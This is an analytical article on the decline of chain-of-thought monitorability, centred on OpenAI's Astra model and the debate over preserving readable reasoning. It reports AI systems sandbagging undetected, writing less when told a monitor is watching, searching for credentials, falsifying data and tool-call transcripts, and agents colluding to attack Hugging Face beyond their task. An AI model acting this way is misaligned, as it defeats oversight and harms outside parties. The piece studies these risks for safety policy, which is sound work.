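On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Its unnamed source, who knew about the model's development, thought the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that companies would take the technique further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that OpenAI had used recurrence.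 When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to this statement.

If GPT-4 took 100 steps per word, Astra could take at most 200, and it would still have to write down most of a long piece of reasoning. Pachocki's statement allows a larger difference between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could be four times as deep as Sol if Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4.

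Some researchers found the answer reassuring. One, who posts as xuan, compared a little recurrence to adding more layers, which developers have always done, and thought it would be alarming only if a model ran something like a hundred passes before each word. Others cared more about the direction of the change than its size. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written Korbak and colleagues' 2025 defence of monitoring, which asked developers to report changes like this one.

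### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on Guan and colleagues' evaluations. The model under test did a task, and a monitor then answered a question about what it had done. OpenAI let the monitor see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

Astra scored lower than Sol on g-mean² at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought, mainly because Astra writes less. At the same medium setting, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap disappeared among longer chains of thought of similar length.

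Two tests were exceptions. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a medical question shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. The other concerned destructive actions. On impossible programming tasks, Astra remained harder to monitor when the researchers compared short chains of thought of similar length. OpenAI attributes this mostly to how the monitor judged borderline cases, but also to Astra's tendency to describe its workarounds in mildly euphemistic terms, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but it fits the motivated reasoning that Pachocki has warned about.

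Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because in two tests Astra's final answers mentioned the planted influence more often. OpenAI traced much of the rest to the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and in one test Astra had hidden its misconduct less well. Monitors that saw everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse on Astra, so its clearer actions did not make up for the missing reasoning.

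The table compares the two models on other measures from the system card.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, AI Security Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Severe misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 |
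| Minor misbehaviour flagged in the same tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning mentioned that the task might be a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

OpenAI's controllability figures are for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so if the researchers hadn't matched lengths, a model that writes little would seem better at controlling its reasoning than it is. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored 1.7% at the same length.

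In one example, the researchers asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else in their reasoning. The two earlier models discussed the instruction and named possible answers. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. Answering the question required only memory. This suggests why controllability and no-CoT capability might rise together, since a model can write whatever it is told to when its answer doesn't depend on what it writes.

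The AI Security Institute measured no-CoT capability on competition mathematics as the time people need for problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's figure was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times Sol's, but the institute warned that the estimate may be too high because of contamination. Astra may have remembered some answers if the problems, or close copies of them, were in its training data. The institute also had little time and did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models could when it had to give a number immediately and couldn't move its working into a tool call or the final answer. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI does not plan to sell access to Astra with reasoning turned off.

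The institute found that the reasoning Astra did write was also more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases, although a reader could generally follow it. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that outside users normally rely on were missing.

OpenAI also instructed the models to misbehave without being caught. This tests what a model can do, which may be very different from what it tends to do. In one test, OpenAI told the models to sandbag, meaning to do badly on purpose, and to avoid detection. A monitor reading their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors on questions about dangerous knowledge, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Sandbagging is hard to detect from actions too, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental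 one.

Monitors that saw everything did much better when the misconduct itself was visible. They caught every attack Astra made on a planted target, and nearly every instance of sabotage when OpenAI tuned them to be suspicious. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. Sol did not react to monitoring this way.

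Astra still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems to solve during programming work, choosing ones that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor looking for unrelated mathematics detected it every time. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that reasoning can help with a harmful task even if no line of it looks harmful. Detecting mathematics with a monitor set to look for it is also easier than detecting misconduct of an unknown kind.

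### Fewer bad actions and less to judge them by

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because the model behaved better. To estimate how it would act in use, the company had each model continue 54,218 past tasks from its employees' work with its programming agent, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged Astra 53% less often for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. The monitor also flagged less deception, exfiltration and reward hacking, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

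OpenAI's monitor normally reads the chain of thought, so fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to detect. If Astra and Sol misbehaved severely at the same rate, the monitor would have to catch Astra's cases less than half as often as Sol's (34/73 is about 0.47). This seems unlikely, because a person can recognise deleted data without reading any reasoning. Missed cases are a more plausible explanation for deception and concealed uncertainty, which depend on what the model knew.

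Mowshowitz similarly argues that several of the system card's reassuring findings rely on reading a chain of thought that the card itself describes as less informative. Astra's greater awareness of tests adds to the doubt. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but this couldn't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

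Outside testers had mixed results. Apollo Research gave the models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems, in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard this as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often wrote that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's chain of thought could still be revealing. In the transcripts that the institute examined most closely, Astra always considered there whether the target was within its task, and it often attacked anyway.

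The safety of the trade depends on how often a model misbehaves and what share of that misbehaviour monitors miss, both of which OpenAI can measure only roughly. If a new model misbehaves half as often but monitors miss twice the share, the same amount goes unnoticed. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, adds that a fixed amount of misalignment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

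### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the decline to a general rise in ability. It is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant pressure on Astra's chain of thought by grading it, and "quite confident" that changes in the architecture do not explain the rise in controllability. Its main evidence is that controllability and no-CoT capability have risen together over several generations of its models. Pachocki lists three contributing factors. First, models reason while communicating with people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise much of that communication, which makes the boundary of private reasoning less clear. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

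After the first reports, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra's design might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He recognised that the recurrence was probably limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning, but he worried most that companies would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in hidden form. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but thought companies were already in something of a race to the bottom. Their objections are mostly about where the technique could lead, so OpenAI could be right about Astra without answering them.

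Mowshowitz accepts OpenAI's explanation that rising ability accounts for much of the decline, but he thinks the change is too large for the existing trend and that something else must have contributed. He mainly suspects recurrent depth, but also accidental pressure on the chain of thought and pretraining text that describes how companies monitor their models. He finds OpenAI's explanation the most worrying, because a company can undo a design choice or a training error but will not want to undo an increase in ability.

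In the system card, OpenAI denies only that architecture explains the rise in controllability. Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, who then worked at OpenAI, also said that architecture did not cause the decline in monitorability. The system card gives less support for this broader claim. Recurrent depth should affect monitoring mainly through no-CoT capability, by letting the model finish more of a problem before it writes anything. OpenAI found that Astra's lower monitorability comes mostly from shorter and emptier chains of thought. The architecture could therefore have made Astra harder to monitor even if it had no effect on the model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning.

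OpenAI's confidence that it didn't grade the reasoning also calls for caution, because it had assumed the same about several earlier models before a new check found otherwise. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis of the effects of such grading from the safety documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that exposed the chain of thought to grading, the share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this exposure, the share stayed about the same.

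Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, controls its chain of thought better than any of the models current in October 2026. Nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when Google released the model. The older model's higher score suggests that controllability does not depend on ability alone. However, one person suggested in a reply that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an outlier in several ways, so the result may not apply to models in general.

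### The November study and perplexity

On 10 November a team that included Pachocki published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examined two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and controllability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability.

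This partly supports both sides, since it links no-CoT capability to the general improvement in pretraining, as OpenAI had argued in September, but also to architecture, as its critics had. The team concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It called the proxies imperfect, and neither measures how much misbehaviour a monitor catches. A model may be able to solve a problem silently or disguise its reasoning without doing either. In Astra's case, however, scores on the direct tests of monitorability fell as both proxies rose.

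The controllability result appears to reverse OpenAI's March finding that reinforcement learning made models much less able to control their reasoning. OpenAI had already reported in September that Astra's controllability, unlike its predecessors', rose during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had taught earlier models to reason at length, which makes control harder and could account for part of the March result. But Astra's control was far higher than Sol's even at the same length, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Pachocki's remark about communication suggests another. Reinforcement learning now includes more work with people and other agents, and a model that learns to control what it writes to them might also learn to control what it writes in its own reasoning. Nobody has shown that this is the cause. Whatever the cause, the March result doesn't hold for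 every kind of reinforcement learning, and developers can't count on more training to keep a model's reasoning candid.

As developers add more model-written text to the training data, a trained model's default becomes less purely an imitation of humans. OpenAI's study links such text with greater control over the reasoning.

The team measured pretraining by perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the undecided model divided its probability equally among three cities. Its loss was 1.099, so its perplexity was e^1.099 = 3, the number of cities. The matching model's loss of 0.613 gives a perplexity of about 1.85. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and developers have pursued it since the first GPT models.

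Getting better at predicting text probably makes a model better at silent reasoning, because it predicts each word without a chain of thought. Some pretraining documents work out 347 × 28 line by line, and a model learns to write out the steps by predicting each line from the previous one. Others give only the result, 9,716. To predict those digits, the model has to do the multiplication inside its layers, and learning to do so lowers its loss.

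*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) gathers evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity strongly predicts what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post argues that architectural changes can raise this ability further, and mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer. If architecture does have this effect, limiting perplexity would not be enough to keep models writing out their reasoning, because a developer could hold perplexity constant and add recurrence.

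Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a humorous summary written by an AI, gives figures relevant to the dispute over Astra. It puts Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend of earlier models on one benchmark, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which pulled the line towards Astra and made the model look less unusual, so the post uses a line fitted without it. These figures need checking against the original, since the site jokes about its own errors. If they are right, perplexity does not account for all of Astra's silent ability. Recurrence would explain the excess, and so would test questions that had leaked into the training data.

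Drawing on its testing of models before release, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) had called it luck that models reason in natural language, and had listed a shift towards hidden reasoning among the four developments that could end this. The commercial reason for the shift is the same one that led companies to adopt written reasoning when models could do little in a single pass: they want to get more out of their models, and they are now paying for ones that can do more in a single pass.

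### What readable reasoning showed about the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 showed how much investigators can learn from a chain of thought. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a known software flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

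METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Greenblatt and two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. They relied mainly on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought.

Within hours, some of the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass the test, yet they kept looking for ways to cheat for days. This would have been puzzling without their reasoning, which showed that they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built any such check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although an observer might have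 guessed from the break-in that they wanted to steal the answers. Many also recognised in their reasoning, before they joined the attack, that it was outside their task. Clearer instructions might do little to prevent a repeat by agents that knew they were breaking the rules, though they would help an agent that had misunderstood its task.

The chain of thought also let the investigators compare the agents' reasoning with their recorded actions. The agents expected someone to read their transcripts, so they did a lot of research into how to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified tool calls, all on a small scale. The reasoning around a falsified call could show that the agent had meant to falsify it.

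The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which they describe as often unreliable. In some passages they weren't sure what the agent had meant. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders have to take much of the interpretation on trust. The attack also went on for days while the agents were writing down what they were doing. Hashim notes that many people think OpenAI could have stopped it much sooner by monitoring the reasoning better. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every use of Astra that involves tools, both inside the company and among its customers.

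Greenblatt later wrote that hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. If they had written down as little of their reasoning as Astra often does, the investigators would have had to rely more on the agents' messages and tool calls, and some of the tool calls were false.

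## What the record says about the value of promoting safer designs

OpenAI adopted written reasoning because it made its models better at their work, and this later let investigators follow the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. No safety organisation had to persuade the company to adopt it. Much the same is true of training on human text and of tool calls, so a sceptic can argue that advocacy for safer designs was redundant. On this view, the alignment tax on all three properties was negative, so companies would have adopted them anyway and their advocates could have spent their time on something else.

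Evidence of independent discovery supports those who doubt the value of promoting safer designs. Paul Christiano, whose early proposals came closest to today's systems, recalled in 2023 that OpenAI's staff were discussing written reasoning before they trained GPT-3. He also noted that LangChain and AutoGPT, two early kits for building agents, became popular before they worked well.

### What a campaign is worth

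The argument depends on three quantities. Let B be the yearly benefit of having a property, Δp the amount by which advocacy raises the probability that companies adopt it, and T the number of years it then lasts. The value of advocacy is

V = B × Δp × T.

Suppose a property is worth 100 units a year for five years (all figures here are invented). Companies are 95% likely to adopt it because it makes money, and a campaign raises that to 97%. The campaign is worth 100 × 0.02 × 5 = 10 units. Even a campaign that made adoption certain would be worth only 25 units.

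Now suppose companies already have the property but have begun to find it expensive, so it has a 30% chance of surviving the next five years. A campaign that raises the chance to 40% is worth 100 × 0.10 × 5 = 50 units. (For simplicity, this counts a property that doesn't survive as lost from the start.)

Saving a threatened property doesn't necessarily take more persuasion than promoting a profitable one. Persuasion can be measured by the change in the odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising a profitable property's chance of adoption from 95% to 97% multiplies the odds by 1.7, from 19 to 32.3, while raising a threatened property's chance from 30% to 40% multiplies them by only about 1.6, from 0.43 to 0.67. The same amount of persuasion would raise a 2% chance to about 3%, a gain of only about one percentage point. Advocacy therefore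 raises the chance of adoption most where companies could go either way, and little where a design is very profitable or very costly.

In these terms, the sceptic claims that the starting probability was close to 1 for all three properties. That seems right for training on human text and for written reasoning. It is less clear for plain-language instruction, where the safety researchers' method beat the alternatives on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

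### Requests that industry did not grant

Anyone who starts with the features of today's products and looks back for people who wanted them will find only the requests that came true. Companies rarely adopt something that doesn't pay, so nearly every feature on such a list will have a commercial explanation. Safety researchers also wanted things that companies mostly did without:

- AI that knows little or nothing about human psychology, as Kumar and Garrabrant proposed.
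- Drexler's many bounded services in place of general-purpose agents.
- A person who decides whether to act on each of the system's recommendations, as in Karnofsky's tool AI.
- Goals written as an exact utility function, which was the Singularity Institute's hope.
- Process-based training, which rewards a model for good steps instead of good results. In the online discussion of Korbak and colleagues' paper, a researcher who favours this method recalled that perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, had wanted it for safety reasons.

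These failures of adoption weaken the claim that the market supplies whatever safety requires. They don't show that advocacy works either, since people argued for all of these properties with little success. Where the safer design had a large commercial disadvantage, arguments alone seem to have done very little to make adoption more likely.

Safety researchers also helped to create some of the properties that industry adopted. They suggested WebGPT and developed preference training, which Pachocki calls "key to training early AI assistants". Safety also affected how companies present written reasoning. According to Pachocki, OpenAI understood the value of monitoring while it was developing its first reasoning models. He says it hid the raw reasoning of o1-preview from users mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to train it to look presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors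 from copying it. Pachocki helps to run OpenAI and gave this account two years later, and both reasons favoured the same choice. But OpenAI also tried to keep its own graders from seeing the reasoning, which it would have had no reason to do if it had cared only about copying.

Earlier adoption can be valuable even when adoption is certain. If a property worth 100 units a year arrives six months early, the gain is 50 units, the same as in the example of the threatened property. This probably overstates the value of early work, because a year of readable reasoning was worth much less in 2022, when models could do little harm, than it is now. The main benefit of an early start is time for research. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared more than two and a half years before o1, and safety researchers used that time to work out what would make written reasoning trustworthy.

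### Whether preference training did more harm than good

Preference training is the best test of whether promoting a safer design can backfire, because safety researchers developed it deliberately and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT. Christiano defended the work in 2023. He wrote that when he joined OpenAI in 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many safety researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to study harder problems, such as how people can judge work they don't understand, and thought the basic method had to work first. He also expected it to produce realistic failures to study, such as models that mislead the people who rate them.

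Critics argue that preference training made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that it mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed that his work on preference training and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not the top ten. He estimated that this work brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

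Oliver Habryka found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought preference training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI by starting a race between Microsoft and Google. He also pointed out that no company focused on capabilities had set up its own preference training in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved a good deal since GPT-3, but ordinary people hadn't noticed until ChatGPT, the first version they could easily talk to. He expected the release of GPT-4 would have had the same effect.

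The two were closer than they first appeared. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. On that basis, Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen, because he thought the extra money went more directly into the race for AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to preference training, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Neither could measure this. When Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened its users, Habryka took it as a sign of what companies would have sold without preference training. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without preference training did not share all its faults.

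Habryka also identified a tension in the usual defence. Some people had argued that safety work on preference training was valuable because it would not otherwise happen, and others that it did no harm because it would have happened anyway. If C is the harm that the property does each year, the formula becomes

V = (B − C) × Δp × T.

A small Δp shrinks both the benefit and the harm, so nobody can assume a large Δp for the benefits and a small one for the harms. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop preference training, and that the point of doing it early was to start sooner on the next problem. But he conceded that much of the follow-up research, in which AI systems debate or split up tasks, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited, which he considered the most convincing argument that the early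 work had little impact.

Other readers worried about how preference training affects the human-imitation prior. One argued that a pretrained model's predictions are anchored to the real world and that preference training shifts them in ways nobody understands. Christiano doubted that predicting web text was any safer than predicting what people in a laboratory would write, but he agreed that a model trained to please its raters might find harmful ways to do so.

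The argument that preference training did serious harm depends mostly on how much a few weeks matter. The benefit is just as hard to measure, but it has lasted, and Pachocki still lists preference training among the concrete advances in alignment. He adds that such advances have usually been closely tied to general progress in AI, so the side effect that worried Habryka may come with any safety method that companies find useful.

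### An attempt to keep readable reasoning

Once a safe property is no longer commercially useful, someone has to defend it deliberately. People have tried to do this for readable reasoning by asking AI developers to preserve it. The requests are dated and some of the results are public, so this is the closest thing in the record to an experiment on whether advocacy works, although we can't compare it with an industry that received no such requests.

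The campaign's main document is the position paper that Korbak and colleagues published in July 2025. They made three recommendations to developers.

1. Develop standard tests of monitorability.
2. Publish the results in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.
3. Use the scores in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training.

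They made no recommendation on whether to show users a model's written reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company that published it would be tempted to train the model to make it look harmless. They also warned against firm commitments to keep written reasoning exactly as it is, because rewarding good reasoning steps might make models much safer. They thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment.

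Developers acted on the first two recommendations fairly quickly. In a November 2025 talk, Korbak cited system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that discussed monitorability. A month later, OpenAI published its large set of tests and called on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability. The paper did not prompt all of this work. *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that GPT-5's system card was the first in which a leading developer said it monitored reasoning in real use. That card came out only a few weeks after the paper, so OpenAI had probably built the system already.

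Disclosure is still incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to give outsiders access to the reasoning and to publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is to what the model does, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much detection improves when the monitor can read the text. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none covered all four.

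The third recommendation had much less effect. OpenAI measured the decline in Astra's monitorability, described it at length and released the model. The public first learned of the change in architecture from a news report. The campaign did not prevent the loss of monitorability but did make it visible, since two years earlier a developer might not have measured it at all.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, turned the paper's advice into industry norms in January 2026. The Forum advised members to publish evaluations, not to train reasoning to "look nice", and to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought until tools for examining a model's internals offer similar insight. It qualified the advice on training and on design with "all else equal". That condition is never met for a new architecture, because a company considers one when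 it expects better or cheaper results. Seven months later OpenAI, a founding member, could release Astra, a model with recurrent depth, without clearly breaking the norm, because Astra still needs written reasoning for long problems.

### Promises, duties and a common standard

OpenAI's rule against grading the chain of thought constrains the company more than publishing test results does. It shaped how OpenAI set rewards and gave the company a reason to build the check that found the accidental grading. But it addresses only one cause of decline, because no rule about rewards can stop better pretraining or a new architecture from letting models do more reasoning without writing it out.

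With Astra, OpenAI added a promise, reported by The Stack, that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit was, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has reached it. The exception is sensible in principle, because monitoring matters less if other evidence of safety is strong, but OpenAI would decide whether that evidence was good enough. The wider monitoring of Astra's tool use is more tangible than this promise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing it requires as significant, so the company is accepting an alignment tax.

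A company's promise to follow a safety norm is fragile if its rivals gain by breaking that norm. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each earn 10 while both keep their models' reasoning readable. If one switches alone to cheaper hidden reasoning, it earns 12 and its rival earns 7. If both switch, the savings go to customers, both companies lose a useful safety check, and each earns 9. Each company earns more by switching whatever its rival does (12 rather than 10, or 9 rather than 7), but both earn less than if neither had switched. A penalty of more than 2 for switching would remove the incentive.

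How strong the penalty has to be depends on what Delaney and colleagues call the monitorability tax. Their options range from voluntary agreements to national laws and international treaties. All of them require a way to verify that companies comply, and governments could start building one now, before choosing an option.

Several people asked for a common standard after the reports about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to get one established across the industry and warned that it would need careful technical definitions and goodwill. Korbak hoped that companies would commit never to train a leading model with fully hidden reasoning. Micah Carroll thought that shared limits should be in every company's interest, because nobody wants a very capable model that can do severe harm undetected. Pachocki wants governments or independent auditors to enforce safety requirements for continued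 development. The companies had not agreed to any such limit when OpenAI published its November study.

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring companies to report. Constantin reports that its code of practice turns the position paper's request into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the position paper, was one of the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release, the European Commission gained the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Regulators can therefore demand to know about a decline that companies once could have kept private.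 But a duty to report sets no minimum, so a company could meet it by accurately reporting that nobody can monitor its model.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as safety components, to build in the logging needed to monitor risks, according to The Stack. For those systems, logged actions, one of the benefits safety researchers hoped for from tool calls, no longer depend on whether customers want to pay for them.

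A newer argument comes from law. In *Suspicious Minds*, published by Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) contend that gains in AI capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Their examples include the Hugging Face attack, an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack could establish that many agents knew they were outside their task only because the agents had written it down. The article gives legislators a reason to act that doesn't rely on forecasts of an AI takeover, though it binds no company.

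It is less clear whether the campaign has slowed the loss of monitorability. Pachocki's quick public assurance that the depth of Astra's computation was limited suggests that breaking the norm had become embarrassing. Technical difficulty may also have held the company back, since the researcher who posts as xuan thought that models with many passes would be hard to train. Monitorability fell anyway. The campaign had the most effect on what companies measure and disclose. It had some effect on how they train models, and no demonstrable effect on whether they release them.

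### Adapt, steer or protect

Some safety researchers conclude from this history that they should adapt to whichever design companies choose. In September 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that written reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that any strategy based on keeping it readable would eventually fail. The early proposals support this view, since most described systems that companies did not build. Researchers who had prepared only for Drexler's services would have had little to offer when general models arrived. Christiano similarly expects most effective safety work to come when people can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

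Adapting requires another method of monitoring. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, and one of its employees predicted that within a year these would work better than reading the chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt doubted it, and said that if they did, it might be only because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that even if something will eventually break, that is no reason to break it early while it is still useful and has no replacement. Delaney and colleagues recommend research on monitoring the next generation of designs in case efforts to preserve the present ones fail, which supports funding adaptation without giving up on preservation.

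Others want to steer development towards safer designs. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development, which means slowing technologies that increase the risk of catastrophe and speeding up those that reduce it. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it into a policy proposal in 2022, distinguishing technologies that make another technology safer, technologies that defend against its misuse, and substitutes that do the same job at lower risk, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels. An agent that reasons in readable text is a substitute in this sense for one trained to plan internally.

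The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so a policy can succeed even if every technology eventually arrives. An assessment of the policy must also include its side effects. Christiano worked through an example for language-model agents. He guessed that improving them enough to bring AI forward by one day would slow later progress by about half a day, because companies would already have made the easy improvements. He also thought a day was worth roughly twice as much once AI is powerful, since researchers and governments would then be working harder on the risks. On these guesses, the loss and gain cancel out (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0). He thought the later slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days, which gives totals from −1 to +0.8. The case for speeding up agents therefore depended on whether they were safer than the alternative and whether companies needed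 the help.

Promoting safer designs also requires knowing which designs are safer, and safety researchers have repeatedly disagreed about that. Kumar and Garrabrant saw human modelling as a danger, while Christiano relied on it. Some researchers wanted to train models' reasoning steps directly, and many now ask companies not to. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that training the reasoning may be the right approach even if it makes monitoring worse. If a campaign for process-based training had succeeded in 2020, researchers might have lost the candid reasoning they now want to keep.

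The third position is to protect the useful properties that models already have. Its supporters can name these properties, test for them and observe when they decline, which nobody could do for tool AI in 2012. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and for understanding models, and thinks losing it would be a major tragedy. In the formula, protection starts from a lower probability than adoption did, so a push raises that probability more. Each additional year of protection also comes when models are more capable, so B is larger.

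The approach has weaknesses. Korbak and colleagues warned that monitoring could create a false sense of safety. If greater capability leads models to write down less of their reasoning, the penalty for keeping it readable will rise with every generation, and companies that accept a norm when the penalty is 1% may abandon it at 20%. A promise to use one technique might also remain in place after the technique stops being useful, so some researchers prefer to protect monitorability in general and let developers choose how to achieve it.

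Technical work could lower the cost of keeping AI reasoning readable, and companies would then need less persuading to do it. Anwar and colleagues' repair method is an early attempt. It can lengthen the reasoning, which costs money, but if that cost fell far enough, readable reasoning would again be the cheaper choice. Until then, keeping reasoning readable depends on companies that accept a loss or on rules that impose the same loss on their competitors.
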